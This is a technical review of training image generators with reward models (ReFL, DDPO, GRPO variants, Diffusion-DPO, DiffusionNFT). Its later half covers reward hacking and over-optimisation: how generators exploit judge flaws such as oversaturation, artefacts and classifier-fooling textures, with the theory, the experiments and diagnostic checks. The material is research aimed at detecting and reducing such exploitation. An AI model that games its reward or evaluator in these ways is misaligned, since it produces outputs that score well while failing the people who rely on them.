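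In each pass of ReFL, the generator runs normally to a step chosen at random from the last ten, then jumps to a prediction of the finished picture. ImageReward scores the prediction, and the gradient of that score goes back through the jump only. To limit overfitting, the team alternated these updates with ordinary training on pictures from a set of 625,000.

People who ranked pictures for 466 prompts from real users preferred the ReFL version to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons. The same study tested training the generator repeatedly on its own highest-scoring pictures, a method similar to DreamSync. This version won 49.9% of comparisons after one round and 21.0% after three.

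Clark and colleagues developed DRaFT, a method that always finishes the picture before scoring it. The gradient then goes back through the last K steps, where K can be anything from 1 to all 50. They got better results from small values of K, even with the same number of updates. One reason is that gradients can grow as they pass through more steps. If each step amplified a small change by 10%, 50 steps would multiply it by 117, and the updates would become erratic.

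A variant called DRaFT-LV gets more than one gradient from each picture. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture, has the generator remove it, scores the result and adds the gradient of that score to the original one. Doing this twice per picture made training about twice as efficient as with K = 1, for roughly 10% more computation.

Prabhudesai and colleagues reached a different conclusion about K with a similar method, AlignProp. Using all 50 steps made the generator produce the same picture for every prompt within two epochs (rounds of training), and using very few steps also worked badly. They chose K at random between 0 and 50 for each update, which gave an average HPSv2 score of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for K = 10 and 2.91 for K = 1.

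They argue that a gradient covering only the last few steps mostly improves fine detail, because the early steps determine what the picture contains. Switching off the trained LoRA in those early steps did change the content. However, the generator uses the same weights at every step, and Clark and colleagues found that a LoRA trained only through the last step altered the whole generation process. The two teams used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different training settings, so their results don't establish the best value of K for other generators.

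With HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred AlignProp's images to Stable Diffusion 1.5's for quality in 79.2% of comparisons, and to ReFL's in 71.2%. Each question received 500 responses. Clark and colleagues relied more on scores and examples. After training with a mixture of three scoring models, their generator almost always showed a raccoon washing dishes when asked for one, while the base model did so less than half the time. The trained generator also sometimes added detail when the prompt called for a simple style.

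In *TextCraftor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) pass the gradient back through the denoising network to the text encoder, and train only the encoder. It learns to represent a plain prompt in a way that leads to higher-scoring pictures.

### Reinforcing the steps that led to a good picture

Reinforcement learning needs only the judge's score, so it also works with judges that provide no gradients. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used version, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

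Many diffusion samplers add a little random noise at every step. The network computes a mean for the next, slightly cleaner array, and the sampler draws the actual array from a bell curve around that mean. DDPO treats each draw as a decision. The reward arrives only when the picture is finished, and all the decisions that led to it share the credit:

gradient of J = average of r · Σ gradient of log p(next array | current array, c)

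If the sampler draws 0.52 for one value in the array, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient of log p with respect to the mean is (0.52 − 0.50)/0.1², or 2. A reward of 1 therefore pushes the mean up towards 0.52, and a reward of −1 pushes it down. Most draws had little to do with the score, so a single picture gives a very unreliable direction. These chance effects average out only over many pictures, which is the main reason the method is slow.

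In one pass, the generator makes a batch of pictures, and the program records every intermediate array. The judge scores the finished pictures, and the developer updates the weights. To get several updates from the same batch, DDPO multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. It also limits this ratio's effect on the update, since old pictures become less reliable for training once the generator has changed.

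Black and colleagues could choose any judge, and one reward they used was the picture's file size after compression. For another, the general multimodal model LLaVA described what was happening in the picture, and a language tool measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. This made it possible to judge, without human ratings, whether the picture matched its prompt.

Training is much faster when it can use gradients. Clark and colleagues raised the LAION score over 200 times as fast as DDPO did. On four processors, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. On animals left out of training, the average LAION score was 5.64 for Stable Diffusion, 6.82 with DDPO and 8.71 with AlignProp. These results measure gains in the score, which may not reflect how good the pictures are. An average of 8.71 is far above 6.5, the usual mark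 for high quality, and the predictor's scores match people's ratings less closely at the extremes.

Newer methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from language models. Because scores aren't reliably comparable across prompts, GRPO makes a group of pictures for the same prompt and compares each picture i with the rest:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

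He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write out the full objective, which averages the following over all pictures and steps:

min( ratio·A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

The ratio again compares a step's probability under the new and old weights. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a picture has A = 1. Once the new weights make one of its steps 1.2 times as likely as before, raising that step's probability further adds nothing to the objective. For a picture with A = −1, there is no further gain from lowering a step's probability below 0.8 times its old value. Large changes therefore have to build up over several batches of new pictures.

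### Adding randomness to flow models

GRPO trains by raising or lowering the probability of sampling steps, so it can't work directly with an ordinary flow-matching sampler. That sampler subtracts the predicted velocity and adds no noise. Different starting noises still give different pictures, but each step has only one possible outcome, which leaves no probability to adjust.

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by converting the sampler into a random one. In the form given by *Neighbor GRPO* (2025), one step of size Δ at noise level s becomes

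h_next = h_t − Δ·v − (σ²/2s)·n + σ·z

n is the network's estimate of the noise already in the array, z is fresh random noise, and σ sets the strength of z. The first two terms are the ordinary step. The third term removes some of the old noise to compensate for the fresh noise.

An example shows why the amounts match. Suppose s is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, and ignore the ordinary step. The third term removes 0.01/(2 × 0.5) = 0.01 of the old noise, leaving 0.49. Independent noises combine by their squares, and 0.49² + 0.1² = 0.2501, so the total noise level is still about 0.50. The network therefore receives arrays as noisy as those it learned from. In the limit of very small steps, the random sampler produces the same distribution of pictures as the original sampler, but each step now has a probability that GRPO can use.

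Flow-GRPO also saves time by taking only 10 denoising steps during training. These images are rougher than the ones a user would get, but they are good enough to tell which attempts are better. DanceGRPO, the method behind DanceFlux, appeared in the same month and also adapted GRPO to flow models.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the added noise. MixGRPO uses random steps for part of the process and ordinary steps for the rest. *Neighbor GRPO* avoids the random sampler altogether. Another weakness is that every step in generating a picture gets the same credit, even though one may have set the composition and another only sharpened the hair. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) addresses this.

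### Learning from ranked pairs

A developer who already has pairs of pictures in which people preferred one to the other may not need a separate reward. Diffusion-DPO, published in 2023, adapts direct preference optimisation to image generators.

The method starts from a known result, which He and colleagues also use. When training maximises reward − β·KL, the best possible generator gives each picture the probability

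p(x) = p_ref(x)·exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where p_ref is the probability under the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β·log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ) + β·log Z

A generator's own probabilities therefore imply a reward. The last term is the same for every picture made from a given prompt, so it disappears when two pictures are compared. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives something to train on directly, with w for the winner and l for the loser:

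loss = log( 1 + exp( −β·[ log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − log(p(l)/p_ref(l)) ] ) )

A diffusion model can't readily compute the probability of a whole picture, so Diffusion-DPO uses its denoising error instead. A picture that the model denoises more accurately than the reference model does counts as having become more probable. With e for the squared error, the loss becomes

loss = log( 1 + exp( k·[ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] ) )

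where k combines β with other constants. One pass takes a ranked pair, adds the same amount of noise to both pictures, computes the four errors and updates the weights. It doesn't generate any pictures.

Suppose all four errors start at 0.40 and k is 10. The bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the winner's error to 0.36 and raises the loser's to 0.42, the bracket becomes −0.06 and the loss falls to 0.44. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so if the winner's error instead rose to 0.45 and the loser's to 0.60, the loss would fall further, to 0.20, although the generator had become worse at producing the picture people liked.

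In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also criticise the approximations needed to replace the probabilities. The pairs also go out of date as generators improve. A developer can instead collect new pairs from the current generator, with people or a judge choosing the winners, but this brings back much of the work that the method saves.

### Weighting the ordinary loss

The last approach keeps the generator's original training loss. In reward-weighted regression, the generator makes pictures, the judge scores them, and the generator trains on them as if they were real, with higher-scoring pictures given more weight. A common weight is exp(b·r), where r is the score and b sets how strongly it affects the weight.

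Such weights are never negative, so the generator still learns a little from its worst pictures. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, people preferred the version trained this way to the base model only 39.5% of the time. Black and colleagues also found this method less effective than DDPO, even over several rounds.

DiffusionNFT, short for diffusion negative-aware fine-tuning, also learns from pictures to move away from. It turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1. In the version used by Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the weight is

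weight = ½ + ½·clip( A/5, −1, 1 )

where A is the distance of a picture's score from the mean for its prompt, divided by the spread of scores in the whole batch. The cap of 5 means that only a picture five spreads above the mean would get the full weight of 1.

Suppose four pictures for one prompt score 1, 0, 0 and −1 relative to their mean, and the spread is 1. Dividing the scores by 5 gives 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Halving these and adding 0.5 gives weights of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

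The loss uses these weights to combine two errors:

loss = weight·(v⁺ − u)² + (1 − weight)·(v⁻ − u)²

Here u is the true velocity for the picture, noise − h, as in ordinary training. The two predictions come from the new model's velocity v and the velocity v_old of the model that made the pictures:

v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v

v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v

This β is a separate setting from the one in the KL penalty. When it is 1, v⁺ is simply the new prediction, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows where a single picture pulls the prediction:

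v = v_old + (2·weight − 1)·(u − v_old)

If v_old is 0.5 and u is 1.0, the picture with weight 0.6 moves the prediction to 0.6, a fifth of the way towards u. The two pictures with weight 0.5 leave it at 0.5, and the picture with weight 0.4 moves it to 0.4, away from u. In real training, each picture has its own u, and the network's prediction becomes a compromise between all their effects.

In one pass, the generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and the judge scores them. The program converts the scores to weights, adds fresh noise to the finished pictures and updates the model with the loss above. This training doesn't need the intermediate arrays or a random sampler, so the developer can use whichever sampler makes the best pictures. The program then moves the model that makes the pictures part of the way towards the newly trained one.

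Zheng and colleagues found that training was sensitive to this last setting. Copying the new weights over completely after every pass gave fast early progress and then a collapse, while copying them very slowly slowed training, so they started with fast copying and reduced the rate later. Removing the v⁻ term made the rewards collapse almost at once. DreamSync trained only on good pictures without such a collapse, but it stopped after three rounds.

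DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO when the two were compared on one reward at a time. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the table shows some of the results. GenEval measures whether the picture contains the right objects.

| Version | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | LAION score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, without guidance | 0.24 | 20.51 | 0.204 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
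| Base, with guidance | 0.63 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 23.50 | 0.316 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT, trained on five rewards | 0.94 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

The DiffusionNFT version works without classifier-free guidance, so it needs only one velocity per step instead of two. Its starting point also lacks guidance, which makes the improvement look larger than a user would notice, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Flow-GRPO's version lost accuracy on GenEval because PickScore was its only reward. The LAION and ImageReward columns are better measures of general quality because neither method trained on those scores. They aren't fully independent, though, since different scoring models can give high scores to the same polished look.

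### Computation, stability and exposure to exploitation

| Method | Needs gradients from the judge | Main cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | No | n pictures for every request | Small gains from large n |
| Starting-noise optimisation | Yes | A new search for every request | Each picture can exploit the judge |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | Yes | Memory for the steps the gradient passes through | Growing gradients and rapid collapse |
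| DDPO, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | No | Many pictures, with all their intermediate arrays | Unreliable directions, so slow progress |
| Diffusion-DPO | No judge during training | Collecting ranked pairs | Approximate probabilities and ageing pairs |
| DiffusionNFT | No | Many pictures, but only the finished ones | Collapse if the copying is too fast |

When the judge provides gradients, as HPSv3 does, ReFL or DRaFT is probably the way to find out how a reward affects a generator with the least compute. When the judge is a multimodal model that runs as an online service, a developer can use reinforcement learning or a weighted loss, and DiffusionNFT is the faster of these in published results. Diffusion-DPO suits a developer who has many recent comparisons but not enough compute to generate images throughout training.

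It is less clear which methods exploit a judge's flaws most. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, mention a hypothesis from earlier work that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to this because they use the judge's gradients. These gradients show which pixel changes would raise the score, including changes that no person would count as an improvement.

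In one experiment that illustrates the danger, Clark and colleagues trained a generator to turn the prompt "mouse" into pictures that an image classifier would label "cat". The generator produced mouse shapes with cat-like textures. The classifier labelled these as cats, though a person would still have seen mice.

But withholding the gradients doesn't remove the judge's flaws. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generator on a human preference score, and its results on their measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. A fair test of the hypothesis would compare pictures from different methods at the same score rather than after the same number of updates, because a method that raises the score 200 times as fast will also reach the judge's flaws sooner.

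### Use in released models

Companies now use preferences to train their image generators. Alibaba trained Qwen-Image-2.0-RL with scores from multimodal judges, and Krea used comparisons by its own annotators in a late stage of training Krea 2.

Ban and colleagues provide the clearest figures for strong current models. They work mainly at Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks generators by people's votes. They used DiffusionNFT to train LoRAs for two released models, FLUX.2 [dev] (32 billion parameters) and Ideogram 4 (9.3 billion). For each update of FLUX.2 [dev], the judges scored 1,152 pictures, 24 for each of 48 prompts.

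In blind votes on the leaderboard, FLUX.2 [dev] rose from 1,133 to 1,202 Elo points. Under the usual formula, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, or a 53% win rate. This gain is less certain because the new version's rating has a margin of error of ±13 points. Arena also trained one of its judges on about 5 million earlier votes from the same leaderboard. Training therefore fitted the generators to the tastes of the kind of people who later voted on them, and other users might notice less improvement.

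These gains came from a reward that combined a preference model with checks on the picture's content. The same algorithm did much worse with a preference model as the only reward. Gemini, the evaluator, preferred the trained FLUX.2 [dev] to the base model in 46% of comparisons when PickScore supplied the reward, and in 51% when Arena's own preference model did. For Ideogram 4, the figures were 33% and 27%, even though every run with that model also included a reward for rendering text correctly. At least for generators that are already this good, the choice of reward seems to matter more than how quickly the algorithm raises it.

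## How over-optimisation shows and why it happens

A judge can rate ordinary pictures well and still give its highest scores to bad ones. The formal definition of reward hacking describes this situation. Let J_proxy and J_true be the average proxy reward and the average true reward of a generator's pictures. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if the set of possible generators contains an old and a new one such that

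J_proxy(new) > J_proxy(old) and J_true(new) < J_true(old)

A proxy reward is unhackable if switching from one behaviour to another never raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. A learned judge will hardly ever meet this standard across all randomised behaviours. For a finite list of behaviours, non-constant unhackable proxies always exist, but the developer's judge may not be one of them.

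*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example that applies equally to pictures. Suppose a generator can make only three pictures for a prompt, A, B and C. The proxy weights true quality at 0.6 and an irrelevant feature, which is strongest in picture C, at 0.4.

| Picture | Share of the base model's output | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
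| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the base model's output, the proxy looks excellent. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, because C is too rare to matter. But C also has the highest proxy reward. The formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, p = p_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, shows what happens as β falls and training pushes harder:

| β | Shares of A, B and C | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
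|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 89%, 5%, 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77%, 0%, 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31%, 0%, 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Training first replaces B with A, which is a real improvement, and then replaces A with C. The proxy reward rises throughout.

*Correlated Proxies* objects that Skalse and colleagues' standard is too restrictive. It defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the base model's output and getting a result worse than the base model. The example fits this definition because a generator that makes only C has a quality of 0.40, which is below the base model's. At β = 0.01, the generator's quality has fallen from its peak but is still above the base model's, so this is over-optimisation but not reward hacking under this definition.

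Over-optimisation can happen whether the proxy reward's errors are on rare or common outputs. In a similar calculation with five outputs in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), when the proxy overrates rare outputs, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. When the largest error is on an output the base model already makes often, even a restricted form of optimisation ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87.

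### How far quality rises before it falls

Measuring this rise and fall with people would require ratings at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They studied language models, and used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

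For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R = d·(a − b·d), where d = √KL

R is the improvement over the base model, and KL measures how far selection has moved the output from the base model's. The constants a and b depend on the proxy.

The KL divergence of best-of-n selection has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that score lower than a given one. For a random output, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of n, values near 1 are more likely, with density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected outputs gives

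KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b), here about 43 attempts. Eight attempts already give 88% of the maximum improvement, so stopping early loses little. The result falls back to the base model's level at d = a/b, or about 180,000 attempts. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the equation using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it also fit values up to 60,000.

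Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, with its own constants:

R = d·(a − b·log d)

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing how much two methods have optimised. The methods looked more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

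Larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Optimising a larger language model made little difference to where the gold score peaked.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) combines the amount of preference data and the KL budget in one law. With M comparisons and a budget of K, performance grows roughly in proportion to

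√min(log M, K)

Beyond a certain budget, only more data helps, and it helps slowly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 11.5 to 13.8, and the ceiling by only about 10%. Consistent with this, Ban and colleagues trained a preference model on about 5 million votes and still added a separate penalty for reward hacking.

Both studies used a model as the ground truth, so they leave out any difference between what people choose and what they want. Both also tested language models, so a developer can't use their constants to decide when to stop training an image generator.

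### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a classification of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The simplest cause is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for lucky noise, and

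expected gain in quality = gain in score · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, two thirds of the gain in score is a gain in quality. Noise of this kind makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but can't make quality fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Colour could work the same way in pictures. The more vivid of two ordinary pictures may often be better, but that isn't evidence that a picture more vivid than any in the training set would be better still.

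A proxy can also learn a feature that is only correlated with quality, as preference models may have done with attractive faces. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that training on pairwise choices can reward such superficial features.

The spread of the scores matters too. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of good and bad pictures. The good ones score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Scores above 1 are more common among the good pictures (50% against 31%). Scores above 2 are equally common in both groups, but above 4 the bad pictures outnumber the good ones by about 17 to 1. Picking the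 highest-scoring picture therefore helps when there are only a few to choose from, but does harm when there are thousands.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes small changes to a picture to fool a classifier. In reward hacking, training finds similar changes without anyone intending to fool the judge. The paper reports that judges are least robust where a small change alters the score sharply.

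*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows how selection concentrates a judge's errors. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made 16 pictures for each of 398 prompts, and a multimodal model picked the one it judged most likely to match the prompt. A second multimodal model, from a different family, accepted 34.7% of the picks that people considered wrong. It accepted only 18.8% of the wrong pictures from a version of the generator trained with Flow-GRPO, which made one picture per prompt. It accepted 95.0% of the correct pictures in both cases.

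One multimodal model had already chosen each wrong pick over 15 other images, so the errors tended to be ones that such models miss. The judge put best-of-16 about level with the trained generator (0.5 points ahead), but people put it 5.5 points behind. Although the test was about objects, colours and positions rather than beauty, any imperfect judge will select for its own mistakes to some extent.

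The problem is harder to see when the same model both picks and evaluates the images. In *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), ImageReward's own score rose by 270% when it was used to pick images. The corresponding figures were 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because ImageReward's score started low. But its scores also levelled off almost as soon as there was a small pool to choose from. Rawal and colleagues suspect that the scores came to reflect a narrow preference and stopped distinguishing between candidates. Picking with general multimodal models improved every measure by 6% to 14%.

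### Curves from image generators

Developers noticed these problems in the first experiments with reward training. According to Hong and colleagues, the 2023 DRaFT paper reported that images became less varied and showed visual patterns specific to the reward. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) cites the DDPO paper, also from 2023, as discussing similar failures. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) trained generators with both methods on the LAION aesthetic score. Its example pictures had to come from the last version of each generator saved before it significantly collapsed.

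*Are we really tilting?* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a reward unrelated to taste: a picture's average blue value minus its average red and green values. Plain steering of FLUX.1 [dev] towards this reward produced very blue pictures that left out the artist or the candles in the prompt. The reward contained no term for the subject, so leaving it out did not lower the score.

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate a generator's images throughout training. They turned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a preference model, using the same training data as HPSv3, and used it as the reward when training the generator with Flow-GRPO. A second run used HPSv3 as the reward instead. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash each rated images for 2,048 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

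The DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after both outside ratings had peaked. Visible signs of reward hacking appeared in both runs around step 1,020. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, invented details accumulated, and the images drifted towards a few favoured styles.

| Average rating over 18 checkpoints | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (one rating) | 7.29 | 6.53 |
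| Trained with HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained with DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

GPT-5 rated the version trained with HPSv3 worse on average than the base model, while Gemini rated it slightly better. Whether this run counts as reward hacking in the stricter sense therefore depends on which model's ratings are used in place of human ratings.

The two rewards also failed differently. HPSv3 increased saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colours and shapes. DiT-Reward kept the overall structure better but could produce dull colours, faces that didn't belong in the picture and a weaker match with the prompt. Both were trained on the same annotators' choices, so these differences must come from the networks and how they were built. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to generate pictures learns more about their structure, while a multimodal language model interprets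 text better.

Other experiments show a similar pattern with different methods:

- In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores while variety and the match with the prompt fell sharply.
- In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), training on a single preference score made pictures noticeably worse while the reward increased.
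- *ReDiF* (2025) used rewards to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 to work in 5 steps instead of 50. Past a certain point, the reward stayed high or kept rising but the pictures stopped improving. Rewards that compared every pixel reached this point later than rewards based on an image encoder, which registers only some kinds of change.

*ReDiF* also found that when over-optimisation starts doesn't depend on the reward alone. A step count that was safe for one generator may therefore be too high for another.

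The decline isn't always steady. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a Flow-GRPO run that improved slowly for about 500 epochs before artefacts appeared. The artefacts affected almost every prompt at once, but those present at epoch 830 had gone by epoch 835. A developer who looks at only one checkpoint could easily misjudge the run.

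### Four rewards for the same generator

Hong and colleagues' study is the most detailed comparison of how different rewards go wrong. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both understands and generates pictures, with four reward settings:

- HPS, a human preference score
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
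- HPS and Grounding DINO together

The team tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps. Each reward mainly raised its own kind of score. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores went up while the scores for correct objects and meaning went down. With the detector or ORM, the reverse happened. PickScore didn't rise consistently under any reward, even HPS, which, like PickScore, learned from people's choices between pictures. Much of the gain in HPS was therefore probably specific to that model.

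The images differed in the same way. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the detector and ORM produced simple scenes with a centred object, presumably because such objects are easy to recognise. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated.

Under all four settings, the generator produced the same kind of fault, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the judges could detect such faults, the team assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one containing an artefact. A judge got one point for giving the clean picture the higher score and half a point for a tie.

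| Judge | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

HPS did hardly better than chance, and the LAION predictor did worse. The detector and ORM were usually right when they gave two images different scores, but most of their scores were ties, since a chair with five legs still counts as a chair. ImageReward did best, which fits with its annotators having been told to treat malformed objects as serious faults.

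These results explain why the artefacts survive training. HPS barely penalises a third arm, and if images with a third arm happen to have better colours, training can make third arms more common.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward, a judge that checks images only for artefacts. It uses an ordinary multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights unchanged. The team started with the question "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" and improved the wording automatically, using about 200 images known to be clean or faulty.

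In each round, the program collects pictures that the current question gets wrong. A language model analyses why the question failed and writes new versions, and the program keeps those that best separate clean pictures from faulty ones. One resulting question covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the image-understanding model's probability of answering "no", divided by its total probability of answering "yes" or "no". A score close to 1 therefore indicates high confidence that the picture contains no artefacts.

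ArtifactReward was right on 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on 2, an accuracy of 80%. The paper doesn't state whether these pairs were separate from the pictures used to improve the question, so its accuracy on new pictures may be lower.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. GPT-4o rated the pictures on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts need some general knowledge. The table shows the results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

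| Reward used in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
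| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPS alone made the pictures less realistic than the base model's. In the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version, the same training raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, possibly because the smaller model's pictures were poor enough for HPS to still be a useful guide.

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every setting. Where HPS was part of the reward, it also lowered the aesthetic score, from 0.653 to 0.582 when HPS was the only other reward. Hong and colleagues consider this an expected result of less exaggerated colour. If so, GPT-4o's aesthetic rating, like HPS, is partly biased towards saturated images, and people may not find the less saturated ones worse. The study used only models to evaluate the images, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the more realistic ones. ArtifactReward is also an imperfect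 proxy, and harder training could exploit its errors too.

### Recognising the symptoms

Some other symptoms suggest a particular cause. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as results of training on PickScore or HPS. He et al. used a reward for legible text and got noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) treats white backgrounds as a sign of reward hacking. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that the randomness Flow-GRPO and similar methods add during sampling can also leave grain in the picture, which a judge may mistake for fine texture.

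The first check is whether scores not used in training have also improved. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) describes gains confined to the training reward as a likely sign of reward hacking. Gains on other scores don't rule it out, though, because two judges may share a flaw. It also helps to compare full-size images from the base model and several checkpoints, using the same prompts and starting noise. To test for a suspected flaw in the judge, the developer can edit an ordinary picture and see whether the score rises when it shouldn't.

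| Symptom | Likely cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated colours, strong contrast | Preference score that favours vivid pictures | Raise the saturation of base-model pictures and score them again |
| Over-sharpened edges, unnatural lighting | Preference score that treats crispness as quality | Sharpen a good picture too much and see whether its score rises |
| Bare scenes, white backgrounds, one central object | Detector or prompt-matching reward that ignores the setting | Use prompts that describe a busy background |
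| Extra limbs, bent or merged objects | Judge that can't detect structural faults | Score pairs of clean and faulty pictures |
| Fine grain or invented texture | Sampler noise that the judge takes for detail | Add faint grain to a clean picture and see whether its score rises |
| Legible text in a noisy or blurred picture | Reward that measures only the text | Cover the text and judge the rest of the picture |
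| Missing subject or ignored instructions | Reward with too little weight on the prompt | Ask a separate model yes/no questions about the prompt |
| The same stiff pose, face or style everywhere | Narrowing onto a few high-scoring pictures | Make 20 pictures for one prompt and view them side by side |
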